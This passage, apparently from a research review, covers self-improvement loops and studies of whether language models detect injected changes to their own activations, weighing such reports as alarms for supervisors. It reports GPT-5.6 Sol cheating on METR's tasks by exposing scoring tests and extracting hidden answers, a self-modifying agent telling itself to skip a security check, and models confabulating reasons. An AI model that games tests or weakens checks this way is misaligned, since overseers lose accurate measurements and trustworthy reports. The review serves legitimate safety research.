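Developers can prevent the loss by keeping the original data and adding the generated data to it, or by mixing in fresh data at each generation. If 10% of each generation's data is fresh, the gap between the model and the real proportions shrinks by 10% each time, ignoring sampling noise. The fresh share can itself shrink toward zero if it does so slowly enough. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap approaches zero, but with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it never falls below half its original size. When the samples are finite, they must also grow fast enough for the remaining correction to outweigh the noise.

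Chen and colleagues explicitly correct a stronger claim, which they attribute to Zenil, that a loop must degenerate if the outside share of its data tends to zero. Whether it degenerates depends instead on the total correction over time. How little outside information a real system needs is unknown, and Chen and colleagues list that question first among their open problems.

Independent selection is another way to prevent collapse. Most of the data can be synthetic if something other than the model removes faulty examples before the next round of training. But selection can also narrow the range of examples. Chen and colleagues report that when one model sets problems for another, the problem-setter often ends up producing only the few types that earn it a reward, and the other model then runs out of new things to learn.

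### Where the correctness signal comes from

Fresh data can stop a loop from getting worse, but it does not by itself make the loop better. Zenil and colleagues argue this from the ordinary training objective. Call the old model's distribution of outputs *Q* and the successor's *R*. If the successor trains only to predict the old model's output, its average loss is

H(*Q*) + D(*Q* ‖ *R*)

The first term measures how unpredictable the old model's output is, and the successor can't change it. The second measures how far the successor departs from the old model, and it is zero when the two are identical. Perfect training therefore produces a copy, and if imperfect training produces something different, nothing in the objective makes it better. To improve, the loop needs another criterion, and if that criterion comes from the same model, a rising score may only mean that the model's output better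 matches its own judgments. The paper therefore requires a signal of correctness from outside the loop's own output.

Chess and Go programs that learn by playing against themselves generate essentially all of their own training games and become very strong, but they still rely on an outside signal. The rules of the game determine who has won, and the program cannot change them, so it can be completely confident in a bad move and still lose. Language models can now do something similar. Chen and colleagues describe Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which one base model learns both to set problems and to solve them, without any human-written tasks. Like other training on a model's own output, this depends on checkable answers and tends to collapse where no outside check anchors the reward.

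The argument that a loop needs an outside signal can become true by definition, because one can always describe whatever made a successful loop work as its "outside signal". Some results do challenge the argument. Lee and Liang started with only unlabelled questions and had a model check and filter its own solutions, yet its performance improved in mathematics, science and coding, which a strict reading of the argument rules out.

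The invented example above suggests how both can be right. A model that already finds the correct answer more often than any other can become more reliable by reinforcing its most frequent answer, but doing so can't correct a settled misconception. Zenil and colleagues say they would be refuted by a system that, without independent evaluation or anything equivalent, keeps making discoveries that others can confirm, in one field after another. Better scores on three subjects fall well short of that, though nobody has established where such gains stop.

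### Three measurements from the same runs

The rules of chess determine who has won, but in most tests of AI systems people have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) faced this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

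METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

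| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though the model's behavior was the same in each case. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the aim is to measure what the model achieves within the rules. But it gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly, and any cheating that METR failed to spot still counts as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not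 far beyond the state of the art.

METR had people investigate the cheating, and they said that the measurement had failed. An automatic loop that scored the same runs as successes would have kept the version that cheated most successfully and built on it. Pu and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which Roesner and Kohno gave a self-modifying agent a contaminated set of tasks. The agent added an instruction telling itself to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

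Some loops can catch a faulty measure. Partway through the unattended A-Evolve-Training run, the system's internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on an external target did not change. The system then changed its search policy and began to count a high internal score against a candidate. Chen and colleagues regard this as the first sign in the field that a loop can escape its own faulty evaluator. But the system could find the fault only because it had external results to compare with its internal score.

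### Judging a research direction

There is no agreed way to evaluate choices about what to research next. Results may take years, and nobody finds out what the rejected directions would have produced. The nearest substitute is expert opinion. SoundnessBench, which Chen and colleagues discuss, compares models' verdicts on 1,099 research proposals with reviewers' scores for soundness. The proposals were reconstructed from submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. All twelve frontier models tested tended to be too optimistic, and the benchmark's developers concluded that the models were not yet reliable even as a first filter.

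Polished writing makes it harder to tell an improvement from a mere change. In ResearchArena, coding agents carried out whole research projects. When an automatic reviewer saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to the same conference. Reviewers who also looked at the code and data found these scores too generous.

A sound proposal may still not be worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues describe a failure they call frame lock-in, in which a loop has a reliable evaluator, varied data and stable training but keeps working on a question that no longer matters. The other failures in this section leave traces that the loop could record, such as a shrinking range of problems, but frame lock-in leaves none because the loop is still doing well by its own criteria. Access to records of earlier failed attempts can contribute to the problem. These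 records sped up agents' work but could also keep a capable agent from trying something different.

Chen and colleagues think researchers could already build a test that gives a system deliberately stale or misguided objectives and scores it on whether it notices, though nobody has built one. One possible sign of good judgement is abandoning a line of work while its numbers are still improving, if later events show that this was right. Such a test would be very useful, but people would have to decide in advance which objectives are stale, and in real research they often disagree about that.

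## Testing whether a model notices changes to its own internal state

Outside evaluators miss some faults, so it would help if a model could report its own. Suppose retraining leaves an agent strongly biased towards one kind of edit. Its scores look normal, and when the supervisor asks whether anything about its processing seems unusual, it replies that everything seems fine. This answer is useful only if the agent would have said something else had there been a fault it could detect.

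A conversation can't establish whether a model notices changes to its own internal state. Language models learn from a huge amount of text in which people describe their thoughts, moods and reasons, so a model can describe an inner state convincingly whether or not it has access to one. Follow-up questions don't help much, because the model can answer them in the same way. To test a self-report, researchers need another way to know what is going on inside the model, and the easiest is to create the internal state themselves.

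### Four criteria for a genuine report

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, tested whether several of the company's Claude models notice changes to their own internal state. Lindsey first set out four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet.

The first criterion is accuracy, which a model fails if it claims to know something it doesn't. The second is grounding, which requires the description to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it fails the grounding criterion if it is only repeating what it learned in training rather than inspecting its own design.

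The third criterion, internality, requires the state to influence the report through processes inside the model, not through the model reading its own output. Anthropic once altered a Claude model so that it talked incessantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary of Lindsey's work, the model seemed unaware of this until it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly, by which point anyone reading the transcript could have noticed it too.

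Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register that it is in a certain state, not merely turn that state into words. Suppose researchers stimulate the activity associated with the word "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about. The question prompts it to begin "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The sentence is true and has an internal cause, but the model may not have recognised the thought before producing the word.

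The first three criteria together roughly match the definition of introspection used so far, and the fourth demands more. Lindsey did not demonstrate the fourth directly. His indirect evidence depends on the wording of his question, which asked whether the model noticed an unexpected thought. A pull towards the word "love" would not by itself make the model answer "yes". He argues that a model that answers yes when a thought has been injected and no when one hasn't must have registered something about its state, even if only that the state was unusual. Other researchers dispute how much this shows.

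### Concept injection, step by step

Lindsey's method is called concept injection. The numbers below are invented and describe a layer with three units, where a real layer has thousands.

1. Extract. The researcher asks the model to talk about bread and records the activations at one layer just before it answers, say 5, 2 and 9. The average over other words is 4, 2 and 3. The difference, (1, 0, 6), is the vector for bread.
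2. Inject. In a new conversation, the model reads an explanation that researchers may inject thoughts into its network. From just before the question until the end of the answer, the researcher adds the bread vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at the same layer. At strength 2, activations of 3, 7 and 1 become 5, 7 and 13. The text that the model reads does not change.
3. Ask. The question is whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
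4. Compare. The researcher runs control trials with the same text and no injection.
5. Grade. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the answers. A success must be coherent, claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before it mentions the concept.

The last condition enforces internality. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. That answer doesn't count because the model could have inferred the thought from what it had just written.

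### What Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Lindsey got this result at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and at one of the two best injection strengths, so it is close to the most favourable figure available. The effect is still real, because the production models (those Anthropic offers to customers) gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none. The base models Lindsey tried, which had no post-training, showed no net ability to tell injection trials from controls.

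The injection had to be the right strength for the model to detect it. If it was too weak, the model detected nothing, and if it was too strong, the model hallucinated or produced garbled text. In between, the model sometimes reported no injection even when one was visibly affecting its answer. With the vector for "ocean" in place, it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." This failure is particularly bad for a supervisor because the model's report was wrong even though the altered state had reached its output.

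Lindsey tested two mundane explanations for the successes. The first was that injection simply makes the model more likely to say yes. He injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it did not say yes more often. The second was that the model claimed a detection because that let it talk about the concept. When he told it that it could discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

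The model noticed random vectors, which have no meaning, less readily than concept vectors. When Lindsey injected random vectors, the model noticed none until they were about as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that size it noticed 9 out of 100. The concepts it claimed to find followed no pattern, and Lindsey suspects that it made them up. A model can therefore correctly report that something happened without correctly identifying what it was.

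The explanation of the setup also mattered a great deal. With the full explanation, the model gave no false alarms. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the model said yes 20% of the time without injection and 42% of the time with it. This vaguer question is closer to what a supervisor would ask about an unknown fault. Only 2 of the 50 responses under injection suggested introspection, including one that described spaces like concert halls or amphitheaters after an injection of "amphitheaters".

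In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. He then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks, which makes it unlikely that injection works simply by making the model misread its input. But the Opus models did much worse when he removed the words "Answer immediately" from the request.

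### Words put into the model's mouth

The tests described so far ask the model to look for something odd. Lindsey also used prefilling, which means writing part of the model's answer for it, to test whether models consult their internal states when nobody mentions those states.

In one test, a researcher showed a model a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall and asked what word came to mind. Before it could answer, he filled in "bread" as its answer. He then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident. They could have worked this out from the text alone, since bread has nothing to do with crooked paintings.

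Lindsey then ran the conversation again with the bread vector added to the activations on the original sentence, before the prefilled word. The text was identical, but Claude Opus 4.1 now accepted the word as intentional. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the matching vector made the model deny intending the prefilled word less often. Injecting the vector for an unrelated word, or injecting the matching vector after the prefilled answer, did not have the same effect. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier activations.

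The model also invented reasons. In one case it falsely claimed to have been thinking of a short story in which the word "bread" followed a line about a crooked painting, then conceded that the explanation was odd. In another case, where the invented reason was more plausible, it stood by it confidently.

The model's claim that it had meant to say "bread" was grounded, because it depended on a real internal state, but it was false, because Lindsey had written the word. The model also confabulated an explanation. A supervisor would have seen a single fluent reply and could not have told from the reply which part depended on the model's activations and which part the model had made up.

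The best layer for this experiment was just over halfway through the network, and the layer that had worked best in the first experiment had no effect here. Models probably use different mechanisms for the two tasks, so a good result on one kind of self-report is only weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

In his last experiment, Lindsey tested whether models can change their internal states on request. He told them to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence. Their activations on that sentence contained a stronger trace of "aquariums" than when he told them not to think about aquariums, though the instruction not to usually left some trace too. In Opus 4.1, the trace had faded by the final layer, and the written sentence showed no sign of it.

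A newer model can do arithmetic in its head as well as hold a word in mind. In an experiment described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence. Using a tool that reads activations, they found "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. None of the calculation appeared in the text, so a supervisor reading only the text would not have known that the model was calculating anything.

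### Other models and newer ones

Almost everything above comes from one company's study of its own models. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say they could not repeat it directly because the model Lindsey tested is not accessible outside Anthropic. Lindsey also notes that he used only one or a few wordings for each experiment and that his vectors may carry unintended meanings. The Claude models also differ from each other in many ways at once. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the study and did best, but capability did not predict performance well among the others, so there is rather little evidence that introspection will improve with capability.

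Outsiders can run the test on open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same general pattern in several of them. At injection strength 2, Google's Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injected concepts and both detected and named 4.6%, with no false alarms. Leaving out the explanation of the setup hurt performance, as it did with Claude, and both Gemma and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms.

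Even the low rates depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. By default, the model almost always denied the injection, with a sensitivity of 0.3%. When the model was first given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, sensitivity rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Even when the model denied the injection, its activations showed clear signs of it, though these weakened in the last few layers. A denial may therefore reflect how the model has learned to talk about itself more than a lack of information.

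Accuracy also depends on which layer receives the injection. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave an open model, OLMo 3 32B, nine short sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked which one they had altered. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer and 37.7% when they made a change of the same relative size at the seventh. This task is easier than Lindsey's because the model doesn't have to decide whether anything was changed. For the first-layer changes, a simple classifier applied to the activations found the right sentence 99.1% of the time. The comparison favours the classifier, which had learned from labelled examples while the model had seen none, but a supervisor with access to the activations could still use the classifier.

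In the July 2026 paper, researchers injected a concept into Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than Opus 4.1, as it read the question. Sonnet 4.5 named the concept in most trials, compared with 20% for Opus 4.1. But the researchers appear to have prefilled the answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to say what the thought was. With the same opening and no injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". Because the experiment tests only whether the model can name the concept, it can't show whether newer models notice injections more often than Opus 4.1 did.

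### What the model's silence is worth

Suppose that 1% of the changes in a self-improvement loop leave the model with an internal fault, and the supervisor asks the model about each change. If the model does as well as Opus 4.1 at its best, it notices 20% of the faults and never raises a false alarm.

Out of 10,000 changes, 100 are faulty. The model reports 20 of these and says nothing about the other 80. It also says nothing about the 9,900 sound changes. If the model is silent, the chance of a fault is

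80 / (80 + 9,900) ≈ 0.8%

The supervisor has reduced the risk from 1% to 0.8%. The model would have to notice about 90% of faults for the risk to fall to 0.1%.

An alarm is much more informative than silence here. Each of the 20 reports points to a real fault, and checking 20 changes takes little work. But this is true only if the model raises no false alarms, and 100 clean control trials can't establish that. If the true false alarm rate were 3%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 trials. At that rate the model would raise 297 false alarms alongside its 20 correct ones, and only about one alarm in 16 would be real. If the model were instead asked the vaguer question about anything unusual, with Lindsey's detection rate of 42% and false alarm rate of 20%, a yes would raise the chance of a fault from 1% to only about 2%.

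Asking repeatedly helps less than the average detection rate suggests, because a model tends to miss the same things each time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* divides 500 concepts into two roughly equal groups. At strength 4, Gemma detected about 66% of injections in one group and 9% in the other, or about 37% overall. If every concept had the same 37% chance of detection on each attempt, ten attempts would miss only 1% of them. At the two groups' actual rates, and assuming the attempts are independent, ten attempts would miss about a fifth of the concepts, nearly all of them from the group with the 9% rate.

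The 20% figure comes from a laboratory experiment. Lindsey told the model what sort of event to look for, then inserted a single strong concept unrelated to the context, at a layer and strength chosen because they worked. He cautions that it is unclear how the results carry over to more natural conditions. A fault that arises in training could be quite different. If retraining has taught an agent to prefer edits that fool the timer, the preference is in its weights and is active whenever the agent does this kind of work. The model may notice injections by checking for activations that are abnormal in their context. Such a check might miss the learned preference, because retraining would have changed what is normal for that model.

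The detection rate for these faults could be far below 20%, or above it if a fault disrupts the model's processing badly enough. To measure it, researchers would have to create the faults through training and know independently which models had them.

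## How models detect such changes, and whether this is introspection

Nobody can test a model on every fault that training might produce, so a supervisor has to judge how far a good result on injected concepts would carry over to other faults. That depends on how the model produces its answer. The ability may extend to untested faults if "yes" comes from a mechanism that responds to many kinds of unusual activity, but it won't if injecting a concept merely makes the word "yes" more likely. In 2026, researchers traced much of the path from an injected concept to the answer in open models, but they still disagree about whether to call it introspection.

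### How a disturbance turns "no" into "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives the most detailed account of how a model, Gemma3-27B, detects such changes. It uses transcoders, which are separately trained approximations that break a layer's computation into features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as geological terms. The paper finds that two groups of features, acting one after the other, matter for detection.

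The researchers call the first group evidence carriers. Most of them sit just after layer 37 of 62, where the researchers injected the concepts. Each carrier becomes more active as a disturbance in its preferred direction gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small subset has much effect. Some respond to particular concepts, others to general things such as interjections.

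The second group, the gates, sits in later layers and pushes the model towards answering "no". Gates are most active when there is no injection, and the evidence carriers suppress them. The model therefore answers "no" by default, and "yes" only when the carriers suppress enough gates.

An injection can activate carriers in a model and still go unreported, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the gates add 10 points to "no", and "yes" has 6 points from elsewhere. Injecting "bread" activates 50 carriers, each of which reduces the gates' contribution by 0.1 points. That leaves "no" with 5 points, so the model says "yes". Injecting another concept activates only 20 carriers, which leaves "no" with 8 points, so the model denies the injection.

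To test whether the gates affect the answer, the researchers changed the gates' activity directly. When they reset the 200 top-ranked gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their injection-time activity on ordinary prompts, the model claimed to detect something in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore explain much, but not all, of the behaviour.

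Two results count against the simplest sceptical explanation, that some concept vectors point in a direction that promotes "yes". Changing the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" had no meaningful effect on detection. The researchers also took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them, once in each direction. If a single direction controlled the answer, at most one of the two injections could trigger a detection, but both did in 23.3% of pairs.

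Naming the concept and detecting the injection use largely separate mechanisms. Detection worked best when the injection was in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the later layers. When the researchers wrote "yes" for the model and asked only for the concept, resetting the gates reduced correct answers from 57.7% to 46.2%, a much smaller drop than for detection.

### Why post-training matters

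Gemma's base model claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of control trials and in about 40% of trials with low or moderate injection strengths, so its answers didn't indicate whether an injection had occurred. The gates also responded much more weakly to injections in the base model, which suggests that post-training builds this machinery rather than just teaching the model to use it.

The same researchers narrowed down the stage responsible using OLMo, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage of post-training, OLMo raised many false alarms and showed no real ability to tell trials with an injection from trials without one. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO,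 false alarms fell to nearly zero and the model detected a moderate share of injections.

The researchers retrained the fine-tuned version in several ways to find out which part of DPO was responsible. They scored each result by subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate.

| Further training | Detection rate minus false alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
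| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

A negative score means that the model claimed detections more often when there was nothing to detect than when there was. Comparing a better answer with a worse one helped, but the subject of the answers mattered little, because training on any one subject gave the model at least some ability to tell these cases apart. The ability seems to be a by-product, since none of this training taught the model to detect injections. The researchers don't know why comparing answers has this effect.

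Other kinds of self-report may not need post-training. The OLMo base model that Rubin and colleagues tested could often pick out which of nine sentences they had altered. Post-training may matter mainly for the yes-or-no judgement, which also requires a sensible threshold for saying "yes".

### What models learn to say about themselves

Post-training also teaches many models to deny that they have thoughts or inner states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests whether this habit hides real detections. Earlier work had found that refusals depend heavily on one direction in a model's activations, so the paper removes that direction from Gemma's activations. In a hypothetical model with two units and a refusal direction of (1, 0), removing that direction would change activations of (3, 4) to (0, 4).

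Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Training models on pairs of answers that favoured affirming inner states over denying them also increased detection. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a single vector to add to Gemma's activations at all times. It raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts left out of that training, with no false alarms.

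A low score on the injection test therefore partly reflects what a model has learned to say about itself, as the results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had already suggested. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found further signs of this in two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They measured the odds of "yes" against "no" at each layer in trials where the models had denied an injection. In the middle layers, these odds were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the last layers lowered them again.

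How someone asks can also affect whether a model seems open about itself or dismissive. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, asked 115 models which creative writing prompt they would choose for their own enjoyment, and later surveyed them about the quality of their thinking while they wrote. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations, but gave a denial in the later survey in 85%. The study does not establish DeTure's conclusion that developers train models to misrepresent themselves, because it did not examine how the models were trained and had no independent way to tell whether a denial was false.

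Removing the refusal direction would not give a supervisor a good alarm. In the earlier example of 10,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, if the modified Gemma did as well on real faults as on injections, it would report about 64 of the faults and raise about 723 false alarms, so only one alarm in 12 would be real. When it reported nothing, the chance of a fault would fall from 1% to about 0.4%, a larger drop than before the modification. But the modification also weakens the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which few developers would accept in a deployed model.

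### What the injection test leaves open

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning that the model's input alone must not be enough to produce the report. The second, which resembles Lindsey's fourth criterion, is that the report must come from a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another internal state. Every layer of a network works on internal states, so using them isn't enough to meet this condition. Similarly, a thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature, but that alone is little reason to say it represents the temperature.

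Some well-known experiments fail the first condition. In one, Ji-An and colleagues sorted short sentences describing actions into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which seemed to show that it could detect its own activations. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do at least as well using only the initial numerical codes for the words, before any layer had processed them. When they grouped the sentences in a way unrelated to their meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

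Concept injection meets the first condition by design, because it leaves the text unchanged. It has trouble with the second because, in Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct "yes" could mean either. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims with "gaslight trials", in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept and related everything to it. The model's state might well be unusual on these trials, but the cause is in the text.

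They report that four open models often classed gaslight trials as injections, though the detailed results are more mixed. When the only options were an injection or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected real injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but also called many gaslight trials injections. With a third option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen-3-32B tended to report nothing. Gemma largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern with two options but failed with three. Qwen-2.5-72B almost never reported an intervention.

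The models failed the three-option test even though the obsession instruction was in the prompt, so they could have answered correctly just by reading it. This failure weakens the case that their reports track injections in particular. The models may also have misunderstood the question, in which case the result tells us little about what they could report if they understood it. Singh and colleagues say the results were somewhat sensitive to wording, but no wording that worked with two options also worked with three.

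### Noticing without identifying

Lederman and Mahowald accept that models can notice an injection and ask whether they can also identify it. In tests with 821 concepts, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer, counting only coherent answers, and gave no false alarms in a few dozen control trials. It named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer.

Of the 4,733 times Qwen named a wrong concept, 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong answers ought to resemble the right one, as "ocean" resembles "river". Instead, the models produced common, concrete and pleasant words.

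Three further experiments separated detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. In the first, the researchers put the injected word in the conversation beforehand, which raised Qwen's naming rate by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by at most 11.4. In the second, they stopped the injection before the model began its answer. Detection barely changed, but when the injection was at later layers, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. In the third, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones could take about 43. The model seems to first detect that something is odd, and to name the right concept only if the continuing injection steers its answer toward that concept.

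Lederman and Mahowald compare this to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation. Qwen's "yes" counts as introspection under the definition used so far, because it is accurate and has the right internal cause, but its "apple" is a confabulation.

Lederman and Mahowald's controls also give some reason to doubt the "yes" answers. At many layers, injection made Qwen just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, under a strong injection, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. It answered yes 16.3% of the time to an absurd question about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. At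 the better layers, these rates stayed below the rate for the real question. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that there is a real effect on top of the bias toward answering yes, and that open models seem able to introspect.

### Replies from the autumn of 2026

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a test to address these objections. The model reads a text with ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or make no change, and the model must give the label of the altered word or answer "none". Only the first word of the answer counts, so the model can't infer anything from its own writing. A bias towards "yes" doesn't help it choose among ten positions. The three models they tested found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures are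 inflated because the researchers kept only the concepts that had worked best in a preliminary round.

The researchers traced the models' answers to attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A group of 32 gate heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two router heads in a later layer help select which position. When the researchers combined gate-head activity from an injection at one word with router-head activity from an injection at another, the models named the second word in 38% to 40% of trials and the first in 3% to 5%. When they reset the gate heads to their normal state, the models mostly stopped reporting positions, even though the router heads still carried the location.

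*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no single attention head that mattered for detection. This is compatible with the result from Zou and colleagues, because they chose their gate heads as a group and used a task in which information about location has to travel across the text. Both studies found that one mechanism affects whether the model reports a change and another affects what it reports.

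Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly is introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Their experiments suggest that the last condition is met, because the models reach their answers in separable stages. They also partly answer the gaslight trials. When they put the concept word itself into the text without an injection, the models rarely picked out its position. But an out-of-place word is much less odd than an instruction to be obsessed with something, so their models might still have failed the harder test.

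In November 2026, Rubin and colleagues gave a reason for caution in interpreting a model's ability to locate an injection. Early in OLMo's training, a simple classifier reading the model's activations could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model itself still did no better than chance. Even before any training, when the network's weights were random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% in a control with shuffled labels. An injection therefore leaves a trace that a simple classifier can detect even in an untrained network. A trained model may have learned only to report that trace, which would be little evidence that it can report its reasons or goals.

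It is also unclear which disturbances models can notice. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tested two that carry no meaning, switching off a random share of units and adding random numbers. When neither was applied, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most models reported one at least 66% of the time for switched-off units and at least 95.9% of the time for added noise. This suggests a fairly general sensitivity, but when Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size as their concept vectors, models located them no better than chance. The two tasks differ in too many ways to tell which result better predicts whether models would notice a natural fault.

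### Where the two sides agree

The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Singh and colleagues do not claim that models lack introspection. They accept that injection tests involve privileged access and that developers could probably train models to tell injections from odd prompts. They also concede that a model could pass their three-option test without meeting their second condition, for which they have no direct test. The researchers who traced the gates accept that injection is a highly artificial setting and that even defining the difference between real and simulated introspection is hard.

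The remaining dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. Some models can introspect a little, about one kind of event, if the word means giving an accurate report with the right internal cause, but nobody has shown that they can if it requires a dedicated ability to represent one's own states. The factual question that matters to a supervisor is how widely the detection mechanism works and what else triggers it.

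### What a dependable alarm needs

A supervisor can use an alarm that comes from a crude mechanism, just as a smoke detector is useful without understanding fire. Lederman and Mahowald's finding therefore does little to weaken the case for using models as alarms. If a model reliably detects that something is wrong, people can investigate, as long as they ignore its description of the problem.

The gaslight trials are more worrying, because agents in a self-improvement loop constantly read strange text, including crash logs, half-finished code and instructions written by other agents. Suppose that 5% of the 9,900 sound changes in the earlier example involve strange text, and that the model mistakes the text for an internal fault in 40% of those cases. These mistakes alone would add about 200 false alarms to the 20 correct ones, so only one alarm in 11 would be real. Lindsey's control trials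 would not have revealed this problem, because their prompts were ordinary.

Trivial details can also change the false alarm rate. In the test by Zou and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" on about 97% of unaltered texts when the labels were the letters A to J in order, but on only 13% when they were the digits 0 to 9 in random order. A detector this sensitive to labels would need retesting after every prompt change, and in a loop that edits its own harness, the prompt may change every day.

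Singh and colleagues list evidence that would strengthen the case for introspection, much of which would also be of practical use to a supervisor. The internal signal should respond to many kinds of abnormal processing, and researchers should be able to separate it from cues that tend to accompany a fault. For example, if the signal measures only the size of the activations, it will miss a fault that leaves their size unchanged. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) includes a similar separation in a test for models that read images. The model has to report what is in the image, whether it detects an injected concept and what that concept is, and it fails if it reports the concept as part of the image.

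Developers could also train models directly to detect such changes. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections of new concepts, with no false alarms, although the training weakened the models' refusals. High accuracy on such a test doesn't guarantee that a model's reports depend on the right signal. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes hundreds of models trained to report simple internal quantities, such as the activation of a single unit. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports relied on other signals that only correlated with the quantity. Training on values the researchers had deliberately changed made the reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests whether a report and the behaviour it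 describes share an internal cause, though so far only in a simple setting and for groups of models.

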